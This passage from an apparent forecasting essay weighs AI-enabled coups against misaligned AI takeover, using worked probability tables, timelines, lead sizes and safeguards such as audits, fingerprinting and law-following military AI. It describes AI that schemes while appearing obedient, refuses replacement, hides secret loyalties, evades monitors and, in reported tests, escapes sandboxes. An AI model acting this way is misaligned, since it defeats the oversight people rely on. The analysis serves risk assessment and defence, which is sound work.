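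This weakens Finnveden's claim that a coup would be good news about alignment, but it doesn't help the critic's argument, because a coup hasn't prevented an AI takeover if the AI is merely waiting. The critic's argument is now strongest if the plotter's AI is loyal but a competitor is about to build AI that isn't. Alignment is a property of particular systems, so one developer could achieve it while another failed. The plotter might then prevent a real takeover by shutting down every other project, at home and abroad, but he would also have to make sure his own next generation of AI was loyal.

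### How the prospect of a coup raises the risk

The possibility of an AI-enabled coup can raise the risk of AI takeover even if no coup takes place. Another reply to the critic was that people will race harder to build powerful AI if the winner can seize control of a country. Each competitor stands to gain personal power by winning and risks complete domination by losing, so each has more reason to cut corners on safety. That pressure would be weaker if it were clear that nobody could use AI to take over.

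The same reply described a "divide and rule" strategy, in which misaligned AI might offer ambitious people chances to increase their power and gain influence itself each time they accepted. The commenter believed the conquistadors gained power this way. An AI trying this would need people willing to break the rules, and institutions too weak to stop them, which are also the conditions for a coup.

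Someone preparing a coup would have to take steps that alignment researchers fear. Examples from the reply include teaching advanced AI to hide its loyalties and beat alignment audits, deploying it widely without proper safeguards, getting one company's AI into the armed forces, and carrying out an AI adviser's plans without fully understanding them. Each of these makes an AI takeover easier, whether or not the plotter attempts the coup.

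Measures against secret loyalties could be especially useful against both risks. If they make it hard for insiders to insert a hidden aim into the next model, they should also make it harder for a misaligned AI that helps to train that model to pass on its own aims. A forecaster who expects companies to adopt such measures should lower their estimates for both outcomes.

Some precautions could still reduce one risk while increasing the other. Finnveden thought this would vary a lot between measures, and that anyone who considers an AI takeover far worse than a coup needs to check each measure carefully. His example of a measure that would help with both was a government demanding alignment audits because it feared a coup.

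### Rulers in name only

Suppose a general uses AI to overthrow the government and believes he is in control. The AI obeys him for now because a human leader is useful in dealing with other countries, but it is practically certain to end up with the power. Finnveden asked whether a case like this should count as a human takeover or an AI takeover.

He noted that the answer affects whether his argument works. If the case counts as an AI takeover from the start, then genuine human takeovers are good evidence that the AI is aligned, and few of them will be followed by AI takeovers. If it counts as a human takeover, an AI takeover could be quite likely to follow. The label doesn't change how much a coup ultimately reduces the danger from AI, because the same things happen either way.

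It does change how the two likelihoods compare. In the earlier example with hidden failures, mistaken leaders staged coups in 2.5% of futures and then lost power to their AI. A forecaster could count those futures in three ways.

| How to count the mixed futures | Coup | Misaligned takeover | Ratio of coup to takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| As coups only | 12.5% | 8.75% | 1.4 |
| As misaligned takeovers only | 10% | 11.25% | 0.9 |
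| As both | 12.5% | 11.25% | 1.1 |

The chance of at least one of the two outcomes is 21.25% in every row. Counting the mixed futures as both outcomes and then adding the two figures would give 23.75%, which is too high.

The effect grows if mistaken leaders are more common. If 30% of alignment failures led to such a coup, instead of 12.5%, a coup would be 2.3 times as likely as an AI takeover when the mixed futures are counted only as coups, and about 0.8 times as likely when they are counted only as AI takeovers.

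Davidson's reply to Filan suggests he would count a mistaken president's seizure of power as a coup, since he said the coup scenario still holds. He didn't say whether his takeover estimate includes cases where the AI later removes the president. If it does, his two estimates overlap, and the chance of at least one outcome is less than their sum.

A deadline can also unintentionally determine which outcomes a forecast covers. If a coup takes place in 2035 and the AI removes the leader in 2045, a forecast up to 2040 includes only the coup, but one up to 2050 has to account for both.

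One reasonable test of whether the AI has taken over is whether the ruler could still shut it down or replace it. If he could, he has real power, even if he seldom uses it and lets the AI write all his speeches and choose all his policies. An AI that would refuse to be replaced has already taken over, even if it follows every order he gives. The test is clear in principle but hard to apply, because a scheming AI would appear obedient until the ruler tried to remove it. He might never try, particularly if he relied on the same AI to tell him whether he should.

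A ruler could also be a figurehead for another person. Suppose a president stages a coup with military AI that the head of a company has secretly made loyal to himself. The president has lost control of the AI, but it is doing what the company head intended. If the company head then takes power, there have been two coups and no misaligned takeover. A forecaster who treated every disobedient AI as misaligned would wrongly count the second coup as a misaligned takeover.

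A misaligned AI might even propose the coup. It could pick a resentful general, convince him he would win, and keep him as the public face of the new government. From outside, this would look the same as a coup the general had planned himself. If people could never tell the two apart, they wouldn't know which forecast had come true, even with a complete historical record of the seizure.

The least ambiguous way to report the risks is to give separate figures for coups that leave a human in control, AI takeovers without a coup, and coups that end in AI takeover. In the example with hidden failures, these would be 10%, 8.75% and 2.5%.

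## How timelines and the speed of progress change the ratio

The worked examples started from a world where very capable AI already exists. The odds also depend on when it arrives, how fast it improves afterwards, and how far ahead the leading project is. These three can vary separately, though people often lump them together as "timelines". Very capable AI could arrive in 2028 and improve slowly, or arrive in 2045 and improve drastically within a year. In either case, one developer could be far ahead or five could be level.

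### Early and late arrival

If very capable AI arrives early, people have less time to prepare for either outcome. Alignment researchers have fewer years to work, legislators have fewer chances to decide whom military AI should obey, and auditors get less practice at finding hidden loyalties. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists human takeover beside AI takeover among the problems that very fast progress would bring, and argues that some solutions are feasible only in advance. One is an agreement to share power once very capable AI exists, which a country has reason to sign only while it might still lose the race.

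Less preparation raises the risk of AI takeover, but its effect on coups is harder to predict. In the first worked example, alignment held with probability 0.8, and takeover and coup each had a 10% chance. If early arrival cuts the probability of alignment to 0.7 and changes nothing else, the takeover risk rises to 15% and the coup risk falls to about 9%. The two risks would stay equal only if the chance that a small group with obedient AI seizes power rose from 12.5% to about 21%. Weaker laws might cause that increase, but it is a large one.

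Early arrival could even make a coup less likely. Armies would probably still be mostly human, so a president with obedient AI in 2028 would need many soldiers to cooperate. A misaligned AI would have no robot army either, but it wouldn't be limited by a president's term. If nobody noticed its misalignment, it might be able to keep behaving well until the army was automated. Companies replace their models often, so it would probably have to pass its aims on to its successors. If the shortage of military robots cut the chance of a coup with obedient AI to 8%, and there were a 70% chance that alignment held, the coup risk would be 5.6%, little more than a third of the takeover risk.

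Timelines also determine who is in office when very capable AI arrives. The current US presidential term ends in January 2029. Davidson said in 2025 that the president was already enlarging his powers. Someone who finds this alarming should put the coup risk higher if very capable AI arrives before the term ends, while someone who expects worse from the next president should put it higher if it arrives after. A president's ambitions matter less to the risk of AI takeover, although that risk does depend on whether the government makes developers take care.

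### Yearly risk

In July, Davidson estimated the risk of a coup in the United States over 30 years at about 10% with AI and 2% without it. If the risk is the same every year, a yearly risk *r* gives a total of 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ over *n* years. The table gives the yearly risk implied by each total.

| Total risk | Length of the dangerous period | Risk in each of those years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30 years | 0.07% |
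| 10% | 30 years | 0.35% |
| 10% | 5 years | 2.1% |

Spreading the risk evenly over time makes sense for the 2%, because ordinary politics carries some danger every year. It makes much less sense for the 10%, because Davidson saw no risk in the next five years without an intelligence explosion, and he expects the danger to pass eventually. This implies that the yearly risk stays near zero for a while, jumps, and then falls. If the whole 10% were concentrated in five years, each of those years would be about 30 times as dangerous as a year of ordinary politics.

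Suppose a safeguard takes ten years to put in place, starting now, and the total risk is 10% however it is spread over time. If the risk is spread evenly over 30 years, about 3.5 percentage points of it come before the safeguard is ready, and the safeguard can still reduce the rest. If the dangerous years are 2029 to 2033, the safeguard comes too late to help, and a cruder one that took two years would be far better. If they are 2045 to 2049, there is time to finish the ten-year safeguard before they begin.

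The ratio can also depend on the year a forecast ends. Suppose a coup and an AI takeover each have a 10% chance of happening in the 2030s, but the coup risk is spread evenly across the decade and the takeover risk falls entirely in 2035 to 2039. A forecast to the end of 2034 would put a coup at about 5% and a takeover at zero, while a forecast to the end of 2039 would put both at 10%. Coups might come first because a head of state already has authority, and so could seize power with less capable AI than an AI takeover would require. They might come later if they require automated armies.

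### How fast AI improves

An intelligence explosion could come from better software alone. Forethought's 2025 paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* guesses that such an explosion has about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. These figures count only improvements in software, so extra computing power would add to this progress. In one illustration, 30,000 AI researchers who think 30 times as fast as people become 30 million who think 120 times as fast. The paper calls its model a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose specific numbers deserve little confidence. One of its authors later accepted that the range should probably be wider, with more weight on very large explosions.

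Fast progress makes a coup easier because institutions don't speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten times the speed, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Courts can stop an executive coup that unfolds over several years, but they may be too slow to stop one whose decisive steps take a week.

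Alignment has a similar problem. If researchers find a worrying sign in one model, they have to understand it before that model trains its successor. AI could speed up their work, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher. But somebody would have to check the results without being sure that the AI doing the research was aligned.

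An intelligence explosion therefore tends to raise both risks. If it lowered the chance that alignment holds to 70% and raised the chance of a coup given obedient AI to 20%, the worked example would give 14% for a coup and 15% for AI takeover. The ratio would stay close to 1, but the combined risk would rise from 20% to 29%.

The kind of intelligence explosion matters more to the ratio. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish an explosion in software alone from slower-starting ones that also involve better chips and, in the "full-stack" case, the industry that makes them. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and a full-stack explosion to spread it across many countries and industries. A software explosion could therefore give coup plotters exclusive access to far superior AI while the army was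 still mostly human, whereas a full-stack explosion could produce robots to replace the soldiers, but more people would share the power.

### Is progress already accelerating?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software-related tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. The LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every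 version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Models do worse when success is harder to check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Success is also hard to check when choosing a research direction, which AI would have to do well for an intelligence explosion to happen.

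Figures from inside companies are also uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks it gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data contradict the most dramatic forecasts. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the tasks predicted by extrapolating METR's trend are 33 times as long as those OpenAI's AI completes in practice and 41 times as long as those Google's AI completes.

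Progress can be this uneven and still speed up overall. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and a guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these estimates, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

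Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, worked out what a doubling in the speed of AI progress would imply. AI progress comes from more computing power and better software. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that if the extra speed comes only from software, software must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Improving software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the work, so doubling it takes four times as much work and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which brings her estimate to about ten times as much work. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

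One company's benchmark scores are limited evidence for that conclusion, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Still, an intelligence explosion in the next few years looks more plausible than it did when Davidson gave his 10%. A forecaster who agreed with him in 2025 and finds the new evidence convincing should raise both estimates and assign more of the risk to the next few years.

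The evidence is also relevant to coups by AI companies, because a chief executive whose agents fail at more than half of these tasks still depends on staff who might notice a plot. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, this protection could weaken within about 16 months.

### If progress is slow

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar said that worrying about extreme power concentration doesn't require extreme assumptions about an intelligence explosion. She expects significant gaps between developers' AI even without a massive explosion, and long delays before some organisations adopt AI. A few companies and governments could then have workforces 10 or 100 times as large as before while everyone else's stayed the same size. An explosion could make the gaps very big.

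She does assume that AI will eventually do most or all human work. If AI stopped improving today, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the range seen in history. Part of her reasoning is that AI workers would make it much easier to turn wealth into power, which could happen over decades. A billionaire who wants more work done today has to find willing people with the right skills, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. AI workers can be copied as long as there is computing power to run them.

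This doesn't contradict Davidson's view of the next five years, because Hadshar's answer covers slower routes to power and has no deadline.

Slow progress should reduce the risk of both a coup and an AI takeover, because it gives rivals time to catch up, legislators time to act, and researchers time to study one generation of AI before the next arrives. But it also leaves plenty of time for power to become concentrated gradually. Suppose that with slow progress, alignment has a 90% chance of holding, and the chance of a coup if AI is obedient falls to 6%. The coup risk is then 5.4% and the takeover risk 5%. If power also becomes concentrated gradually in 20% of the remaining futures, the total chance that a few people end up in control is about 23%, more than four times the takeover risk. So a forecaster who expects slow progress has to be especially clear about whether gradual concentration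 counts as a coup.

### How far the leader is ahead

A long lead can give a developer exclusive access to the most capable AI, making possible a coup that nobody else has good enough AI to detect or resist. The effect of a long lead on the risk of AI takeover depends on how the leader uses the time. In Greenblatt's Plan C, the leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety. A company with a rival two weeks behind can't do that without falling behind.

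The table uses the worked example again, with invented probabilities and a 50% chance of takeover whenever alignment fails.

| Situation | Alignment holds | Coup, if it holds | Coup risk | Takeover risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.8 | 12.5% | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Narrow lead, everyone racing | 0.7 | 5% | 3.5% | 15% | 0.23 |
| Long lead, not used for safety | 0.8 | 20% | 16% | 10% | 1.6 |
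| Long lead, used for safety | 0.9 | 20% | 18% | 5% | 3.6 |

AI's arrival date and speed of progress mostly change how large the two risks are, but the leading developer's lead over its rivals can raise one risk while lowering the other. The ratio changes by a factor of about 15 between a narrow lead and a long one used for safety. The table probably exaggerates the lead's effect on executive coups, because a president who can order the army to install obedient AI doesn't need one developer to be far ahead and might find it easier to buy from several.

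Published measurements of leads mostly compare closed models, which a company runs on its own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how long open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On December 3, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind the best American ones (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

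These gaps matter to a coup because nobody can cut off opponents' access to a model they have already downloaded. A plotter who controlled every closed model would still face opponents with AI about three months behind, if those opponents had enough computers to run it. The gap also limits how long the leading developer can pause for safety before others have something comparable to its current public models, though a closed rival might get there sooner.

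METR's trend gives a rough idea of how much a three-month lead matters. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model 93 days ahead of another can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long. A lead of 177 days, the size of Ergo's gap, would mean tasks about three times as long. Such advantages would help a plotter, but they seem very unlikely to be enough to overpower a country.

During an intelligence explosion, a lead of the same number of days would mean a much larger gap in capability. If AI were improving at ten times its present pace, a developer 93 days behind would be missing about two and a half years of progress at today's rate. If the trend in task length held, the leader's AI could then handle tasks about 360 times as long as the laggard's could. Nobody knows whether the trend would hold that far, but an explosion could clearly make an ordinary commercial lead decisive even if the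 number of days stayed the same. Rules about who may use the leading models could widen or narrow the gap.

The lead may already be larger than the gap between public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that AI companies have stronger unreleased models. If the leader's best internal model were three months ahead of its public one, someone relying on the best open-weight model would be about six months behind. Money adds to the lead. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, which few people outside the largest companies could afford even with the same model.

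It is less clear how far the leading company is ahead of its closest competitor, which matters most to whether it can slow down without losing its lead. On METR's main measure, a set of benchmark scores, Anthropic is improving at 1.9 times its earlier rate, but the figure is only 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that Anthropic gains about half a year's worth of progress on the field every year. But METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Either would mean that the gap between the two figures comes at least partly from the measurements, so it is weak evidence that one company is pulling away.

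## How control over developers and governments changes the ratio

Even a developer far ahead of others can't be used for a coup unless someone can turn its AI to their own ends without others stopping them. The number of people who would have to cooperate depends on who instructs the AI systems that do research, who can change a model without review, what developers publish, who can use the strongest models, and whether the AI in government and the armed forces follows the law or one person's orders. Laws, contracts and company rules determine these factors, so people may be able to change them sooner than they can solve alignment. Most of these factors also affect the risk of AI takeover, though often by a different amount and sometimes in the opposite direction.

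### Instructing and changing the models

Davidson and colleagues imagine a leading company that builds an AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want it to have ethical limits, but managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. The chief executive could then tell the AI to make the company's next model secretly loyal to him. This might not be illegal, so the AI would comply, whereas human engineers might have refused or told a journalist.

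A company could restore some of this protection by requiring several people to approve any research that uses a lot of computing power. The rule should also reduce the risk of a misaligned AI takeover, because more people would know what each training run was for. But it would probably help less against a misaligned AI than against a person plotting a coup, since the people approving a run might have only the AI's own explanation of it.

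Legitimate research can look like part of a plot, because auditors build models with hidden loyalties to practise finding them. Banning this work would make audits worse. One solution Davidson and colleagues suggest is to allow the work, log it, and later compare the logs with what each person's job required.

Plotters also need a way to alter models. Davidson told AXRP that security work at AI companies focuses on preventing theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A coup plotter inside the company would want to edit the weights, which calls for different defences. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving each stage of development to a different human team, having several people review all the code, and recording a digital fingerprint of the finished model. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights, and it changes if anyone alters them. Filan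 suggested that computer chips could regularly check that a company is running the model it claims to be.

Fingerprinting a model would expose later tampering by a person or a misaligned AI. It couldn't reveal a hidden aim the model already had, so it is useful only alongside good audits.

### Publishing and sharing

Davidson and colleagues want developers to disclose what their models can do, how they trained them to behave, and who uses computing power, how much, and for what. Disclosure would cover models used only inside the company, because those models do the AI research. It makes a coup plot harder to hide and gives outsiders a chance to notice misalignment. Some details would help competitors or attackers, so the most sensitive information would go only to a limited group that included many employees, auditors, officials, and legislators from all the major parties.

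Wider access to the strongest models is less clearly an improvement. It prevents a plotter from having exclusive access, but it also gives powerful AI to a larger number of careless users and gives a misaligned system more places to operate. Davidson and colleagues would vary access by ability. Nearly everyone could have strategic advice, defenders of critical systems would get hacking tools first, staff and auditors would have the AI research tools, and several government bodies would oversee weapons design.

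They strongly advise against letting only one actor have a dangerous ability. Withholding it from everyone is safe only if nobody can get around the restrictions, because the first person to do so would have it alone.

### Military AI and the law

Whether military AI obeys the law or a person may affect the risk of a coup more than any company rule, because a president with an obedient robot army would need little other support to seize power. Davidson and colleagues propose training military AI to refuse illegal orders. They also propose dividing control of it, either by putting small groups of machines under many different officers or by requiring several people to approve orders to a large group, perhaps with a court able to veto them. More tentatively, they suggest forbidding autonomous weapons to fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising.

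The effect on AI takeover is harder to judge. An AI that is allowed to refuse orders has to decide when to refuse, and a misaligned AI could use the law as an excuse to disobey. The proposal that AI should alert independent people when someone asks it to help with a coup has a similar problem, since staff would have to tolerate AI that contacts outsiders on its own judgment. Davidson and colleagues also recommend a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons that humans control and that works regardless of what the AI learned in training. This should help against disloyal weapons, whether or not a person made them disloyal.

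| Arrangement | Coup risk | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
| Several people must approve large AI research projects | Falls | Falls somewhat |
| Nobody can change a model without review | Falls | Falls |
| Developers disclose abilities, training and computing use | Falls | Falls, unless it helps rivals race |
| Many groups can use the strongest models | Falls | Could rise |
| Military AI obeys the law, not a person | Falls, perhaps a lot | Unclear |

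An army that always obeys the law might also preserve bad law. Filan pointed out that the United States exists because part of another country broke away illegally. Davidson had assumed that a nuanced version of law-following would leave people enough room to change the rules together, but he agreed that it might lock in too much. He considered a case in which California declared independence illegally and most Americans supported it. A human army's response would depend on the choices many people made at the time, whereas a robot army's designers would have settled its response in advance, perhaps without realising it.

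The law is often unclear too. Filan said he was only 90% sure that the US Air Force is constitutional, because the Constitution mentions an army and a navy but not an air force. Davidson and colleagues see dangers in every simple way for AI to handle such cases. If it follows the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, those people gain far too much power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup, which courts can't do today because soldiers would be unlikely to support a supreme court that baselessly claimed the powers of the whole government. If it interprets the text for itself, somebody may find a loophole. Davidson suggested on AXRP that AI might predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith.

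Military AI that obeys the law also protects against some coups much better than others. It would refuse to storm Congress, but a leader who had already filled the courts with allies and rewritten the rules, as happened in Venezuela, could give it orders that had become legal. Where the law already gives the ruler nearly unlimited power, such AI would make him more secure. A forecaster who expects military AI to obey the law should therefore lower the odds of an abrupt coup in the United States by much more than the odds of an AI-enabled coup somewhere in the world.

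### Measures that reduce both risks

Audits for hidden goals, transparency, security against insiders and monitoring of large computing use all help against both coups and misalignment, although each risk calls for a different emphasis. Monitoring for misaligned AI focuses on computing that nobody authorised, but monitoring for coups must also examine authorised computing, because a chief executive can approve work that serves his own plot. A system that covers every large use of computing power could catch either.

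Davidson and colleagues think auditors should see a model's inner workings, its training data and, ideally, the training code and its change history, because planting a loyalty may require unusual techniques that show up there. They would prefer outside auditors, but if a company refuses to give outsiders that much access, its own staff could do the deeper audit while outsiders do a more limited one.

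A measure that reduces both risks can still change the ratio. Suppose coups and takeovers each have a 10% chance, and that the coup risk consists of four percentage points from secret loyalties and six from a president who openly demands obedient AI. Suppose also that better audits halve the risk from hidden goals, including secret loyalties. If every takeover depends on a hidden goal, the takeover risk falls to 5%. The coup risk falls only to 8%, because the audits don't reduce the risk from the president's open demands. A coup is then 1.6 times as likely as a takeover.

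Davidson and colleagues accept that a leader who wants to seize power could first remove many of the safeguards. But they argue that a leader can't remove some of them alone, such as government oversight or contract terms that the technology enforces. Others would be harder to remove if they imposed little burden and people understood why they existed. Some leaders might also never think of seizing power unless they saw a clear opportunity, and safeguards could prevent one from arising.

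This answer is fairly convincing for company heads, who answer to governments, but less so for a president, who appoints many of the officials responsible for oversight. A misaligned AI has no authority to dismiss an auditor, at least until people delegate a lot of power to it. So safeguards that look equally effective against both risks will probably be less effective against a coup, although an attempt to remove them would warn everyone else.

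Employees might be tempted to protect a rule against coups by secretly inserting it into their company's AI. When Filan asked about this, Davidson supported whistleblowing but was nervous about secret rules, because inserting one is so similar to planting a secret loyalty. He wanted both secret rules and secret loyalties to be taboo.

### One project or several

Davidson named merging the leading AI projects into one as a measure that could reduce one of the two risks but increase the other. In their report, he and his colleagues considered such a merger a real possibility in the United States, where all the leading developers were then based.

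Supporters of a merger can argue that a merged project, with no domestic competitor to race, could spend more time and money on safety. It might also be better at preventing its models from being stolen or escaping. Davidson and colleagues accept these arguments, although a merger within one country wouldn't end that country's race with others.

Against this, they give several reasons why a merger would make a coup easier:

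- Nobody outside the project would know enough to check its AI for secret loyalties, and its own audits would be unreliable.
- With no competitors to worry about, the project would have less reason to sell its best models, so fewer people outside it would have comparable AI.
- The government and the armed forces would depend on a single supplier, and one hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect every system they used.

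The worked example from earlier shows how much better alignment would have to get to make up for this. Alignment has an 80% chance of holding. If it holds, a small group with obedient AI seizes power 12.5% of the time, and if it fails, misaligned AI takes over half the time. The two risks add up to 20%. The table shows how likely alignment must be to keep the total at 20% if a merger changes the chance of a coup with obedient AI.

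| Chance of a coup if AI is obedient | Chance of alignment needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 |
| 12.5% | 0.80 |
| 15% | 0.86 |
| 20% | 1.00 |
| 25% | No value is high enough |

A merger that raised the chance of a coup from 12.5% to 15% could be worthwhile if it improved alignment moderately. If it doubled the chance to 25%, it would raise the total risk even with perfect alignment. This assumes the two outcomes are equally bad, and someone who thinks AI takeover is much worse would accept a larger increase in coup risk. The design of a merged project also matters, because one that reduced the chance of a coup to 10% would lower the total risk even if it did nothing for alignment.

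Davidson told AXRP that a carefully designed single project would probably have a lower coup risk than today's arrangements, mainly because those arrangements are so poor. Very little constrains the companies' leaders, and no explicit rule stops a president from demanding AI without safeguards for the government and the army. A few competing companies might be in a weak position to refuse.

According to Davidson and colleagues, a merged project would need oversight by courts and legislative committees, and ideally by allied countries. It would also need written rules against using its AI for anyone's political gain, and enough checks among its senior officials that none could act alone. Davidson and colleagues prefer a partnership between government and companies to outright nationalisation, and would let several organisations sell access to the AI the project trained.

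But Davidson thought several regulated projects would probably be better still. They would face similar rules on safety and transparency, and each would have competitors who could notice problems with its models. He ranked the options only by coup risk. For takeover risk, the case for several projects depends on whether they can agree to slow down together, since otherwise each still has a reason to rush.

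OpenAI has said it will work with other frontier developers on voluntary standards and will argue for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. If developers kept to such standards, they would get much of the safety benefit of a merger while remaining separate. However, a voluntary standard is weakest when developers have the most to lose by slowing down, because a developer that ignored it could gain a decisive lead.

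### Developers that check each other

On AXRP, Davidson argued that two separate developers would provide many of the benefits of having several. Each would train its AI with its own methods and code, and each developer's AI would audit the other's for secret loyalties. The armed forces would use both. For example, OpenAI's system might control a robot while Anthropic's had the power to shut it down. A plotter would need both systems to be loyal to the same person, or at least the second one not to intervene.

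If two developers' AIs each have a 10% chance of being loyal to a particular plotter, and those chances are independent, there is only a 1% chance that both are. But the chances may not be independent if the second developer used the first one's AI to build its own, because a loyalty might spread from one to the other. If a loyalty in the first AI had a 50% chance of spreading to the second, the chance that both are loyal would be at least 5%. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that having five drone manufacturers gives little protection if they all design their drones with the same AI.

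Cross-checking probably protects less against misalignment than against planted loyalties, because two companies may well train their AI in similar ways and make the same mistakes. Two systems that each have a 20% chance of being misaligned have a 4% chance of both being misaligned if the failures are independent, but up to a 20% chance if the same training flaw causes both. Misaligned systems might still report each other, since their goals could differ. But Greenblatt's worry that AI systems from different companies could act together applies here too.

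Giving the second AI the power to shut down robots also creates a danger. Davidson argued that a plotter might need only 10% of military AI to be loyal if the rest did nothing. A plotter who controlled the second AI or the remote off-switch could shut down the machines defending the government, then seize power with a small force of his own. These powers would be safer if several people in different parts of government had to agree before anyone could shut down a large part of the army at once.

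Filan suggested that employees who move between companies also help, by spreading technical knowledge and making it harder for one company to get far ahead. Davidson agreed that this narrows the gap between companies. But he thought the main protection against an open conspiracy was having employees at all, because if a company told its staff to keep quiet about a coup, somebody would talk.

### What developers had in place by late 2026

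OpenAI published several accounts of its safeguards in the autumn of 2026, mostly about AI that misbehaves. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes isolating models during research, monitoring and testing them when staff use them, and guarding against misuse and misalignment once customers have access. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argued that a developer should have to document its safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company said it aspires in the longer term to a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence of the kind used in other industries where failures are dangerous.

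OpenAI's containment tests show why the company takes misalignment seriously. Its report *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that OpenAI's strongest models, when set to attack the barriers around models in training, found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes, and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming frontier training.

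Other parts of the system could also help against coups. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a research model produces output. It can halt the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it is designed to stop the models if the system itself fails. A complete record of these jobs is close to what Davidson wants for detecting a plot, as long as people who don't answer to the plotter can read it. But a central switch also gives power to whoever controls it. For example, a chief executive with that control could stop everyone else's models and leave his own running.

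The same applies to monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before any human response, starting with sensors that read a model's internal activity and ending with an automated investigation. If someone could alter the reviewing AI, the human responders might never hear about a problem.

Laws now require some transparency from AI companies, so a chief executive can't end it simply by changing company policy. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to show how its practices fit new requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

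Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, describes who controls the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees can vote only on certain matters.

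Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders can't agree, their share is voted in the same proportions as the public's shares. It lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's power has no end date. When Anthropic filed, the trust had five seats and four trustees, including a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of a national security think tank.

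This arrangement makes it harder for one person to control Anthropic than if a single founder held the majority of votes, but it also gives ordinary shareholders little power to restrain the founders. The trust is the main check on them, and Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, but not one focused on AI safety.

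None of these votes determines who can instruct Anthropic's research AI at a given time. A board can dismiss a chief executive for planting a secret loyalty in an AI, but only if it finds out in time to act. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI. If that reading is right, controlling the research AI's instructions would matter more than controlling shares.

The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 forbids the model to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power over society, the military or the economy. The reasoning is close to Davidson's argument that AI systems that replace people should be able to refuse as those people could. The constitution also requires Claude not to undermine human oversight of AI, so it addresses misaligned takeover as well as coups. But it covers Anthropic's general-access models,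 and a specialised model could follow different rules. The constitution's effect on the odds of a coup depends on whether training makes Claude refuse under pressure, and on who can train a version that doesn't.

### Keeping the strongest models internal

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article citing more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. One idea is to offer outsiders the models' benefits through products for particular fields, such as science and business.

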